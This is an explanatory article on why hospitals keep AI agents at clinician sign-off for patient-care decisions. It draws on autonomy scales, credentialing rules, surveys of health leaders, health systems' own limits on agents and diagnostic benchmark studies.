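# Why healthcare organisations are reluctant to let autonomous AI agents make decisions about patient care

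## What it means to let an AI agent decide about a patient

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using other systems such as the patient record. Hospitals and clinics have begun to use agents, although Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, describe real-world use as early and mostly administrative. A clinician normally has to approve each diagnosis, test or drug the software proposes before it reaches the patient. This case-by-case approval is called sign-off. Delegation means letting a system carry out a clinical action without a person approving that particular case beforehand. Healthcare organisations accept a good deal of AI help when a clinician signs off on it, but they allow very little delegation.

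Sign-off takes clinicians' time. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) uses "digital servitude" for the attention that clinicians lose to fragmented systems and repetitive digital work. An agent that needs a doctor to approve every routine request relieves only part of that burden, so healthcare organisations have a practical reason to want delegation even though they are reluctant to grant it.

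### From advice to action

Clinical decision support is software that informs or advises a clinician, who makes the decision. Hospitals have used it for decades, for example to warn doctors who prescribe two drugs that interact badly. Newer AI tools mostly fill the same role. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes two usual arrangements, one in which the clinician forms a first view before seeing the AI's output and one in which the output is available from the start. In both, the clinician keeps full authority over the decision.

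The simplest chatbots only give text answers. A doctor can ask one what a raised potassium level means in someone taking blood-pressure tablets and get an excellent answer, but the chatbot has not opened the patient's record and cannot order the repeat test it recommends.

An agent may run on the same underlying model as the chatbot, but it is also connected to other software (usually called tools) and works in a loop, with the result of one step determining the next. Ardic (2026), in a short review of clinical agents, describes them as extending decision support by planning towards a goal, using tools and adapting their actions to intermediate results. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to handle refill requests. The agent reads a request, fetches the medication list, looks for the latest blood test, finds that it is a year old, and writes to the patient about a new one before continuing. Nobody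 wrote out this sequence in advance, whereas a conventional alert fires when a fixed rule matches.

What an agent can do to a patient therefore depends heavily on which systems it can change, not just read. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centres, gives several current examples. A tool from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic records, can search clinical data by itself and fill in order sets, the bundles of tests and treatments that a doctor orders together. Other agents send determinations to insurers for prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before treatment) without anyone triggering them. Some inbox tools draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them. The guide argues that failures in such systems happen faster and are harder to trace than a clinician's misreading of a recommendation. Even limited write access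 can matter, because a single summary stored in the record may influence the clinicians and agents who read it later, as Liu and Liu point out.

Staff seem to see this difference without much prompting. In the interviews behind *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses separated consulting a tool from handing over part of a workflow, although the interviewers' briefing had not introduced the distinction. One nurse liked the idea of a system coordinating the next steps automatically, but would still want to know what it had done. (How many products deserve the word "agentic" is disputed; *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), another interview study, found tightly bounded assistance more often than independent action.)

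### Ability, permission and responsibility

People who call an agent "autonomous" may mean that it can do the whole task unaided, that an organisation lets it do so, or that no human answers for the result. Any of these can be true without the others. A final-year medical student may know which dose to prescribe but not be allowed to prescribe it. If a supervising doctor adopts the student's suggestion, the doctor answers for it. Similarly, one hospital can let software send prescription refills while another lets the same software only draft them.

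Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* argues that performance tests do not settle whether anyone could hold an AI system accountable as they would a physician. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for agents in any industry, holds that the autonomy an organisation allows an agent reflects how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume for it. On that view, a hospital could believe every benchmark result and still reasonably refuse to let an agent make decisions about patients. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in clinical care, warns that a single autonomy label can hide who approves high-risk actions and who can override the system.

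The American Medical Association (AMA), a national association of US physicians, has taken a similar approach. In October 2026 it released a non-binding framework for agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework considers separately what the AI does, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under what oversight, and who is responsible for the outcome. Its central principle is that an AI system should earn clinical authority through evidence, so a system's ability is a reason to permit it to act but is not itself permission. However, the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) leaves clinical judgment and accountability with physicians even as the technology becomes more capable.

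A trial in which an agent outperforms doctors is evidence of the agent's ability, which is relevant to whether a hospital should let it make decisions about patients. But the trial does not establish who will be accountable to the family when the agent is wrong, and much of the argument about AI in hospitals overlooks this.

### How hospitals give authority to people

In the United States, a human clinician needs a state licence to practise at all. The hospital then checks the clinician's training, licence and record, a process known as credentialing. Finally, it grants privileges, which specify what the clinician may do in that hospital. A surgeon may have privileges to remove gallbladders but not to operate on hearts.

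Under federal rules, a hospital that takes part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, must have a governing body with legal responsibility for its conduct, according to the eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* for medical staff requires the staff to consist of doctors and, where state law allows, other practitioners whom the governing body finds eligible. A practitioner who holds privileges, and is working within them, must give or order all patient care, according to NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020).

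Telemedicine shows how firmly this system ties authority to individuals. A hospital can buy the services of remote doctors from an outside company, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lets the hospital's medical staff rely on the company's credentialing decisions under certain conditions. The privileges still go to each practitioner rather than to the company.

Trainees are the closest to an exception. A resident, a doctor in specialty training, treats patients under a senior doctor who at first watches closely, then reviews the work once it is done, and eventually is available by phone if needed. Zhai applies this model to an "AI Resident", an agent that prepares low-risk, protocol-based work for a clinician to review. The comparison is useful but limited, because a licensing board can discipline a resident, who is also training to practise independently. An agent is a product, and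 its supplier can replace the version a hospital has come to trust.

An agent has no obvious place in this system because it has no licence, and no privileges to exceed or lose. That hardly matters as long as a physician signs each order, because the order is then the physician's. Without the signature, someone has to explain whose order it was. Hospitals have a partial precedent in standing orders, which let a nurse give a vaccine, for example, without asking a doctor each time. But the nurse is also a licensed professional and can see the patient.

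### Five levels of autonomy

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Liu and Liu (2026) offer a scale from A0 to A4 for describing how much authority an AI system has.

| Level | Name | Who carries out the action | Does a person authorise this case first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Clinician | Yes, by making the decision |
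| A1 | Advisory decision support | Clinician | Yes, by making the decision |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | System, once a person confirms | Yes, by sign-off |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | System, within set limits | No |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | System, adapting its management as it goes | No |

A system's level on the scale depends only on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises the particular case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the system influences the decision, how far its actions reach in time and how much its scope can adapt, but they use these to describe the system, not to set its level.

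The scale applies to one task and one action within a particular workflow, so a product as a whole has no level. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a paper on kidney care, makes a similar distinction between actions. It suggests that an agent might monitor laboratory values and identify missing tests automatically, while other actions would need a clinician's confirmation or go straight to a human. The same agent could therefore be rated A3 for identifying an overdue blood test and A2 for changing a dose.

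### One refill request at each level

A hypothetical 62-year-old patient has had stable blood pressure on lisinopril for two years. She asks through the clinic's website for another three months' supply. A blood test three weeks ago put her potassium at 5.3 millimoles per litre, above the laboratory's upper limit of 5.0. Lisinopril can raise potassium, and a high enough level can disturb the heart's rhythm. But 5.3 is only slightly high, blood cells that break in the sample tube can produce a false reading, and stopping the drug would let her blood pressure climb. A sensible doctor might renew for one month, repeat the test, and ask whether she has started using a salt substitute, since many contain potassium.

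At A0 the software displays the potassium result beside her request. The doctor reads it, decides and writes the prescription. The doctor is also the person who can stop it, simply by not writing. (A pharmacist can query the prescription at this and every later level.)

At A1 the software also recommends renewing for one month and repeating the test. This may well sway the doctor's decision, but the doctor can ignore the advice, and neither order takes effect unless the doctor enters it.

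At A2, the agent prepares the one-month prescription, the laboratory order and a message to the patient, and puts them in the doctor's queue. If the doctor clicks to approve them, the agent carries them out on the doctor's authority. Otherwise, none of them goes ahead. Liu and Liu require this authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. That standard is hard to meet for the fortieth request of the afternoon. If the doctor clicks without reading, the agent is working at A2 only in name, because the approval is not informed.

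At A3, the clinic has set a rule in advance. The agent may renew lisinopril for one month if blood pressure is controlled and potassium is below 5.5. Otherwise it must escalate, which means stopping and passing the case to a clinician. Her potassium is 5.3, so the agent sends the prescription, orders the test and writes to her without a clinician seeing the request. Only the built-in limits can stop the prescription before it is sent. Afterwards, the pharmacist, the patient or a clinician who reads the log in time might still stop it. The human decision in her case was the choice of 5.5 as the threshold, made by people who did not know about her. If they had chosen 5.0, the agent would have escalated her case.

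This level of autonomy already exists in practice. In Utah, an AI service called Doctronic can renew prescriptions from a list of about 190 medicines. It is designed to work alone after early phases of physician review, calling a clinician only when its rules require it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports a criticism by researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public materials do not show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. An agent that could not see her blood test result of 5.3 would renew the lisinopril, however carefully someone had chosen the threshold.

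At A4 the agent manages her blood pressure over months. It renews the drug, repeats the test and lowers the dose when her potassium comes back at 5.6. Later it switches her to a different drug and decides when to check again. A clinician supervising the service can intervene, the patient can refuse, and the clinic can withdraw the agent's permission. Whoever steps in must first work out what has happened so far, possibly from notes the agent wrote.

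### Why the line falls between A2 and A3

Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on the scale. One, between A1 and A2, is the "action-enablement boundary", where software begins to prepare actions that a system can execute. This is a big technical step, because the agent now needs access to orders and messages. It changes less for the patient with the raised potassium, because a doctor still has to approve her refill.

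Crossing the delegation boundary from A2 to A3, by contrast, might not change the software at all. The same agent could prepare the same prescription and send it by the same route, with the clinic having removed one required approval click. But a person with a licence and privileges no longer considers the individual patient before the prescription is sent. A bad refill at A2 requires both a wrong proposal and a wrong approval, whereas at A3 a wrong proposal may be enough. The move also breaks the link between ability, permission and responsibility that hospitals maintain for their staff, because permission now comes from a general rule and no clinician makes the decision in the individual case.

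Liu and Liu's work on recoverability adds another reason: an agent that acts repeatedly helps to create the situation in which it acts next, so a series of defensible steps can end badly over time. Their example is a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular monitoring, who is travelling when a test falls due. Under a protocol that a clinician has approved, an agent reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was in range and closes the task. Each step may be acceptable. But if closing the task removes the only reminder, and nobody is responsible for the postponed test, the patient keeps taking a risky drug unmonitored. Liu and Liu concede that having a human review every small action may be impractical, but they argue that approval at the outset is weaker than approval of each case because it can become outdated as the patient's condition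 changes.

Others have drawn the line in the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the critical transition where advisory support becomes delegated execution, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting orders for approval and placing them autonomously as different levels of agency. This agreement among people who design classifications does not show that patients fare worse at A3. Liu and Liu say that their own examples illustrate the reasoning but do not establish that delegated action is safe or reliable. They also want independent researchers to check whether different assessors would assign the same level to the same system.

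An autonomy level also does not measure how much is at stake. An appointment reminder sent at A3 can do little harm, while a chemotherapy order at A2 can kill the patient if the doctor approves it carelessly. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* accordingly ties the limits on an agent to the consequences of an action and whether anyone can reverse it. Liu and Liu propose controls for withdrawing authority as well as granting it. They treat greater autonomy as optional, so A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

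## How far organisations have gone in operations and in clinical decisions

Some American health systems already let agents route IT tickets or reschedule appointments without prior approval, which corresponds to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. For diagnoses, orders and prescriptions, nearly all the health systems that publicly describe their rules stop at A2 or below. Surveys of healthcare leaders suggest the same pattern, but less reliably, because many are small, most come from vendors, and few include a question about whether software may act on a patient without approval.

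### How many organisations use agents

McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare* surveyed US healthcare leaders in the last quarter of 2025. Of the respondents, 19% said their organisations had implemented agentic AI, and another 51% said they were pursuing proofs of concept. Only 1% had no plans for agents. Generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, was more widely implemented, at 50%, double the share two years earlier.

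The survey behind the 19% covers insurers and technology companies as well as hospitals, as EMARKETER's *GenAI adoption reaches 50% of US healthcare orgs* points out. McKinsey found the technology companies furthest ahead, so the share among hospitals may well be lower. The sample is probably small. The previous year's round had 150 respondents, according to TechTarget, and if the 2025 round was about the same size, the 19% represents fewer than 30 people. The figure also doesn't separate agents that act alone from agents that prepare work for someone to approve.

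Respondents most often named administrative efficiency as the area where multi-agent systems had the greatest potential, while fewer than half named clinical productivity. Yet 54% of those from care organisations had already implemented generative AI for clinical productivity, so hospitals are willing to use AI close to patients when a clinician stays in charge. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, for example, generative AI analyses scans and writes reports, which a radiologist then checks. Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* quotes the chief of emergency radiology, who now needs about 45 seconds per report, compared with 75 seconds at his previous best.

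Wicklund (2025) reports higher figures for agents in *AI Can Diagnose, Prescribe, and Decide. Is it Time to Replace Clinicians?*, a cover story for the trade magazine HealthLeaders. In the survey cited there, 27% of organisations already used agentic AI for automation and another 39% planned to within a year. The article calls this "our survey", but the source line credits a global survey by Blue Prism, which sells automation software, and gives no sample size. In the same survey, 86% of healthcare organisations claimed to use AI extensively.

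Leaders' answers to more specific questions are hard to reconcile with that. Arcadia, a healthcare data company, surveyed 281 leaders from providers, insurers and service organisations in March 2026 at HIMSS, a large health IT conference. Only 14% reported full integration of AI insights at "key decision points", while 53% described the insights as "only partially embedded" in decisions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Healthcare organizations still struggle to operationalize AI at scale*. An insight is advice, so this question concerns A1, not delegation. Qventus, which sells AI tools to hospitals, surveyed and interviewed more than 60 senior IT leaders at medium and large health systems. *The AI pilot to payoff gap is widening* (Qventus, 2026) reports that 4% had scaled AI with measurable outcomes.

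Even in operations, automation is less widespread than the enthusiasm for it suggests. Innovaccer, another vendor, and CHIME, an association of healthcare IT executives, surveyed leaders at 73 provider organisations. According to NewsBreak's *Prior authorizations remain manual at most health systems despite widespread AI use*, 72% said they still handled prior authorisation entirely by hand, and doubts about accuracy held back administrative AI more than cost did. Google Cloud, by contrast, thinks unpredictable costs and technical complexity threaten to keep organisations from moving beyond pilots (Hughes, 2026, *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*). Some apparent caution about patients probably reflects the ordinary difficulty of installing software in a hospital.

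Where agents are widely used, they do a lot of routine work. Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, has an agent that triages every incoming IT ticket. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents — just not on the clinical side* reports more than 150,000 tickets in five months and an estimated 20,000 staff hours saved, or about eight minutes a ticket if both figures cover the same period. Another Intermountain tool has resolved about 35,000 employee questions to human resources, and agents in its call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. Elsewhere, an agent that contacts patients about upcoming colonoscopies cut no-shows and cancellations by 40% in 30 days, according to the American Medical Association's *AI moving fast, health systems need guardrails*. These figures come from the organisations themselves, which reported no comparison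 group. The colonoscopy agent does not decide who needs the procedure, but its work can still affect patients' health because a missed colonoscopy can mean a missed cancer.

### What leaders say about clinical autonomy

Sage Growth Partners, a healthcare consultancy, surveyed 101 executives from large health systems, academic medical centres and independent hospitals in 2025. The American Hospital Association's *How Do Health Executives View AI?* reports that 83% believed AI could improve clinical decision-making, but only 12% thought today's algorithms were "robust enough to rely on". It also reports that 38% completely or somewhat agreed that the algorithms were robust enough, while 36% disagreed and 27% were neutral. The 12% is presumably the group that agreed completely. That figure alone makes the executives look almost uniformly sceptical, although they were divided.

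None of the published Sage results concerns software acting without approval, and an executive might consider an algorithm robust enough to advise a doctor but not to replace one. The investment figures are more informative. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Why many health leaders remain hesitant about AI* reports that 67% of respondents said they were investing in AI to improve patient care and 66% in AI for administration. Investment is about equally common in the two areas, but they differ in what the software is allowed to do.

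A November 2025 survey released by Carta Healthcare did ask about autonomy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* gives the main results:

- 62.5% named misinterpretation of data as the top risk when AI operates without human oversight.
- 12.5% said fully autonomous AI had provided the most value to their organisation so far.
- 75% relied on human validation of AI outputs, and 75% called clinician involvement in design and deployment critically important.
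- 50% said AI should augment human decision-making rather than replace clinical tasks.

Every one of these percentages is a multiple of 12.5, as they would be if the survey had eight respondents. The results would then represent five, one, six, six and four people. With 80 respondents, only nine of the 81 possible values for each result would be multiples of 12.5, so five such results in a row would be a remarkable coincidence. Neither Becker's nor *The Rise of Hybrid Intelligence* (Pennic, 2025) gives a sample size. This does not prove that Reaction Data, the firm that ran the survey, questioned only eight people, but until it publishes the number, there is no good basis for treating the results as a measure of national opinion.

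Samples of this size are common in the field. Commure, which sells AI documentation tools, surveyed 25 technology leaders. *What 25 Health System Leaders Told Us About AI's Path Forward* (Neptune, 2025) reports results of 66.7% and 62.5%, which match 16 and 15 people out of 24 but no whole number out of 25, so one person probably skipped the questions.

The sponsors also have an interest in the results. Carta's survey found that hospital leaders want technology paired with clinical experts, which is what Carta promotes as "hybrid intelligence". Pennic's article describes the leaders as "overwhelmingly rejecting" fully autonomous AI, although only half chose the answer about augmenting human decisions. The 12.5% who named fully autonomous AI as their most valuable kind are also weaker evidence of rejection than they appear, because few hospitals have any and so few could have named it.

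Attendees at a HIMSS session in 2026 seemed more relaxed about agents. Rai Basharat, who works for a company that sells AI governance services, asked a room of health system leaders, clinical informaticists, insurers' staff and IT executives to raise their hands if they would trust an agent to schedule their own mother's surgery. Most did. He then asked them to keep their hands up if they would trust it to approve her prior authorisation. He expected most hands to drop, but most stayed up. Twenty-one participants also answered a live survey, Basharat reports in *Trust Falls and Agentic Calls*. Twelve called themselves cautiously optimistic but in need of more proof, eight were excited and ready to implement, and one was highly sceptical.

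People who attend a session on agents are not typical, and a show of hands in front of colleagues is a crude measure. Still, the result went against the organiser's expectation, unlike that of the Carta survey. These leaders were comfortable with autonomy in general, but they all agreed that a licensed person must stay involved in anything touching diagnosis, treatment planning or medication. Patients may be less united. In a Pew survey reported by CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, 41% of US adults did not want AI making a diagnosis on its own.

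### Twenty interviews about "agentic" AI

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, an interview study led by Stanford researchers, gives the fullest account of where people draw that line and why. The researchers interviewed 20 people in the United States by video between August and December 2025, for about 45 to 60 minutes each. Participants included developers, people who install AI in clinics, and users such as a nurse practitioner and a medical student. The researchers chose some participants to cover these groups and found others through referrals. They developed themes from the transcripts, which ran to about 577 pages. Two researchers independently coded a subset of the transcripts and resolved differences by discussion.

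Participants disagreed about what "agentic" meant. Developers tended to describe planning, memory and the use of tools. One participant said people in healthcare more often mean "automating a workflow with concrete steps". Another would not apply the word to most current products, because they do one task rather than chaining several together. A professor of medicine called it "kind of a buzzword" and complained that what fails one year is promised again the next. Respondents to the adoption surveys who tick "implemented agentic AI" may therefore mean any of these things.

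Participants agreed far more about how deployed systems run. One researcher called them "0% autonomous", with a physician always in the loop, and nearly every participant confirmed that current systems need continuing human oversight. The paper contrasts this with marketing that presents agents as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning, citing articles by the suppliers GE HealthCare and athenahealth. It does not include a systematic survey of marketing, so the contrast rests on a few vendor articles and what participants had seen. The paper also says that autonomy is decreasing in deployment, but a single round of interviews cannot show a change over time.

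The participants' statement that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings is too strong. Software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image has been on the US market since 2018, and Utah's prescription renewal service is designed to work without sign-off on each case. But these are rare exceptions, and the participants were mostly describing the language-model systems around them.

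Participants accepted agents most readily for clinical notes, prior authorisation, billing and scheduling. One said startups concentrate on this work because mistakes do little harm. Participants also accepted clinical decision support when a clinician approves the result. One described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implanted devices that treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. The assistant cuts the clinician's time from 15 minutes to five per patient, and the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. The tasks participants considered out of reach were autonomous diagnosis, complex reasoning over several clinical steps, and real-time intervention in acute care.

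How much could be left to AI depended on more than whether a task was administrative or clinical. The head of a healthcare AI startup warned that unsupervised AI notes in the permanent record would, given enough patients, lead to "terrible mistakes", some of them severe. The professor of medicine thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit can correct a mistake, but not in an emergency room. Another participant gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms. The decision is not dangerous, but an agent that only fills in the forms leaves most of the work undone.

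The sample leans towards people with technical backgrounds at academic centres, companies and research institutions. The researchers acknowledge that hospital administrators, regulators, patients, and frontline clinicians with little exposure to AI were among the less represented groups. The shortage of administrators is a serious gap in explaining why hospitals hesitate, because administrators set the rules. Accenture, a consultancy with a large AI business, funds the lead author, although the findings are not flattering to the industry. The interviews are good evidence of what kinds of reasons people have, but not of how common each reason is.

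### The rules health systems set for themselves

Named executives have described the limits their organisations place on AI agents in more detail than any survey has. In April 2026 Becker's asked health IT leaders how they contain agents, and Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) reprints the article. The table combines their answers with those Becker's published in February.

| Health system | What agents do | Limit on clinical use | Source |
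|---|---|---|---|
| UCHealth, Colorado | Administrative documentation, patient flow, billing, scheduling | AI may recommend and prepare orders, but a clinician must accept each one; agents have no access to ordering | Awesome Capital |
| Yale New Haven Health, Connecticut | Answer, classify and close IT tickets | A person in the loop for all clinical decision and diagnostic support tools | Awesome Capital |
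| Northwestern Medicine, Illinois | Administrative workflows, documentation support, coding | Validation and guardrails before any scaling in high-stakes care | Becker's Hospital Review |
| Mass General Brigham, Massachusetts | Not described | No broad deployment of autonomous clinical agents yet | Becker's Hospital Review |
| HonorHealth, Arizona | Follow-up after discharge, testing before surgery | Agents stay within the departments that are trying them | Becker's Hospital Review |
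| Hoag, California | None deployed | The physician owns the outcome of anything that influences a care decision | Awesome Capital |
| Christ Hospital, Ohio | Not described | Hesitant about any agent until audit, governance and staff training are in place | Awesome Capital |

HonorHealth has come closest to involving agents in clinical decisions, since its agents deal with patients before and after surgery. Its executive reports that patients accepted the agents surprisingly well and that staff could care for more people. Hoag and Christ Hospital have gone the least far, and are reluctant to use agents in general, not just for clinical decisions.

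UCHealth sets a fixed limit on its agents but lets them earn more autonomy within it. They start in a "shadow-like mode" and gain autonomy as they prove accurate, subject to permissions, logs and a switch that turns them off immediately. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Parkview Health and others now design such a switch before a tool launches. An off switch limits the damage from a faulty agent but, unlike sign-off, it helps only after somebody has noticed the fault.

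As of October 2026, technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere still ruled out some uses of AI, as Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy*. But some leaders expect the rules to loosen. The chief AI officer of UCI Health in California says in Qventus' *Beyond the Pilot* (2026) that governance has a human in the loop today but may not tomorrow. At a meeting in San Diego in May, her counterpart at UC San Diego Health described what amounts to a move from A2 to A3, with clinicians reviewing the AI's actions afterwards. Healthmonix's *Beneath the waterline*, a vendor's account of the meeting, counts four organisations that had moved past pure assistance. An American Hospital Association panel was more cautious. *Avoiding Missteps* (American Hospital Association, 2026) describes autonomy as "a dial, not a switch" and reports that the panellists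 agreed human oversight remains essential.

The consultancy BCG argues in *AI won't fix your healthcare system. Redesigning it will* that advisory AI alone cannot solve shortages of capacity and access, and that selected systems should triage, diagnose and monitor without a physician approving each action. BCG sells the kind of redesign it recommends, just as Carta sells the human validation its survey favours. The capacity argument is still fair, because sign-off takes so much of clinicians' time.

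Executives' descriptions of the rules may also differ from what happens on the wards. *Bots in charge* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey by Imprivata, a digital security company, in which 72% of health industry leaders said that AI tools or agents were in use without formal IT approval. Basharat cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of 518 healthcare workers from December 2025, in which one in ten said they had used an unauthorised AI tool for direct patient care. An unapproved chatbot does not have an agent's access to orders, so this use does not amount to hidden delegation on a large scale.

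### Evidence from outside the United States

Most of this evidence is American, and the international figures below measure the use of AI but not whether anyone signs off on what it does. McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*, from a global survey of 1,993 people across industries in mid-2025, puts the use of agents for knowledge management in healthcare at 14%. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, surveyed more than 600 people in healthcare and life sciences worldwide, and Daily Guardian's *NVIDIA survey* reports that 70% of their organisations actively use AI.

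In late 2025, a participant in the Stanford-led interviews said that only one system built on a large language model had approval as a medical device in the European Union, and that it answers questions under a clinician's direct oversight. This is one person's account, and it concerns product approval, not the rules of European hospitals.

### Reading motives from stated attitudes

Executives give different reasons for very similar rules, and each could be right about their own organisation. Richard Zane, UCHealth's chief medical and innovation officer, attributes its limit to "regulation, liability, and culture" rather than to what the models can do. Northwestern's executive cites patient safety and a tolerance for error of "essentially zero". Kathy Azeez-Narain of Hoag says she set her limit partly out of respect for the humanity that patient care requires.

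Survey percentages cannot settle which reason matters most, because the questions and answer options shape the results. When Basharat asked for the single biggest barrier to trust, 57% chose hallucinations (confident false statements by an AI) and clinical inaccuracy, 19% the loss of human empathy, 14% privacy and security, and 10% hidden bias. These add up to 100%, so legal liability was probably not an option. When a separate question raised it, two thirds of the same people wanted an entirely new model of shared liability. Carta asked about the risks of AI working without oversight, which invites answers about mistakes rather than lawsuits.

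Fear of error and fear of blame are hard to separate. The startup head in the Stanford-led study said that society has no appropriate framework for using something that is "sometimes wrong" when the stakes are high. Doctors are sometimes wrong too, but there are established ways of dealing with their errors. His objection is about both accuracy and accountability, and in a survey he would have to choose between them.

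People also tend to give the reasons that sound best, and patient safety sounds better in a trade magazine than cost. Zafar Chaudry of Seattle Children's Hospital, who was franker than most, told Wicklund that he could connect a patient to a clinician within 70 seconds, and that this was cheaper than building an AI tool for the purpose.

Yale New Haven lets administrative agents act alone, with periodic audits, once they exceed a benchmark threshold. It describes no such threshold for clinical tools and always requires a person. If accuracy were the only obstacle, one would expect a clinical threshold too, set much higher. The hospital's chief digital health officer names immature liability frameworks and the risk of harm as the major barriers to agents that deliver care. But the hospital may also believe that no existing benchmark is good enough to set a clinical threshold, in which case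 the concern would still be accuracy.

A better test would be to see what hospitals do when only one obstacle changes. If a state changed who pays for an agent's mistakes and hospitals then began delegating decisions to software they already had, liability would look like the main constraint. If the law stayed the same and hospitals began delegating after seeing better evidence of reliability, Zane would have been wrong about his own hospital.

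## Whether AI agents are reliable enough to decide alone

Many clinicians and executives would say agents should stay at A2 because they are not reliable enough, a simpler reason than law or culture. They would argue that agents should not act on patients alone because agents still make errors, those errors are harder to foresee than a clinician's, and a clinical error can be irreversible. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, reach a similar conclusion about large language models, the text-trained systems on which most current agents run.

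The risk that AI agents will make irreversible errors is not quite enough to show that they should not act alone, because doctors also make such errors and hardly anyone draws that conclusion about them. The argument also has to show that patients do better when a clinician decides, which is the hardest part to establish.

### Which errors are irreversible

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug and wants to continue treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, recommended giving the drug again, more slowly and with other medicines beforehand. If an agent at A3 carried out Gemini's plan, she could have a fatal reaction.

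A needless blood test, on the other hand, would take a little of her time. So the first premise is true of only some actions, which is a reason to keep those actions away from agents but not to ban delegation altogether.

Failing to act can also cause permanent harm. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted were omissions, such as the AI not recommending an important test. A clinician who signs off on the AI's decisions can prevent an omission only by noticing what is missing.

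### Diagnosis from written records

In April 2026 the journal *Science* published a comparison between physicians and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers tested the model on 76 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital, at triage, first contact with a doctor, and admission. Two doctors, who did not know which assessments came from the AI, judged that it matched or beat the human specialists at every stage, according to NDTV's *AI Diagnoses Rare Diseases Better Than Doctors, Major Study Finds*. Its advantage was greatest at triage, when the least information was available.

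That comparison used two experienced physicians, so its human baseline is narrow. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) also reports that Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thinks the model would have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

Microsoft announced a larger gap between AI and physicians in October. Its MAI-DxO system simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. It was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) puts its accuracy at 83%. It also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical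 AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), but all of these results came from a simulation.

Google tested its diagnostic system AMIE on real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). At a Boston primary care clinic, 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis eight weeks after the visit. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%. Evaluators who did not know which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's rated them about as highly as the clinicians', although the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

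However, the clinicians had received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit, so the two sets of diagnoses were not independent. A physician also watched every chat live and never had to interrupt, but corrected any mistakes with the patient afterwards. The results are encouraging for AMIE as an assistant, but a hospital can learn little from them about what would happen without supervision.

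Google DeepMind's "AI co-clinician" made one critical error in 98 realistic primary care queries, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, but a sample this small is also compatible with a true critical error rate of 4 or 5%. In 120 simulated telemedicine visits, with doctors playing the patients, experienced physicians did better than the AI, particularly at spotting critical warning signs.

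These results strongly suggest that AI can diagnose as well as a doctor from a written description, but a diagnosis on its own is advice, not a decision about the patient's care.

### Agents working in a patient record

To decide alone, an agent must also find the relevant facts and place the right order. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford. In a working record system loaded with disguised patient records, the agent had to search the record, interpret what it found, order tests or drugs, and write a note. Tasks took an average of 27 calls to the system's tools, and a task counted as a success only if the agent completed all of it.

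The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt. It completed 57% at least once in three attempts, but only 28% all three times. So on roughly three tasks in ten, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

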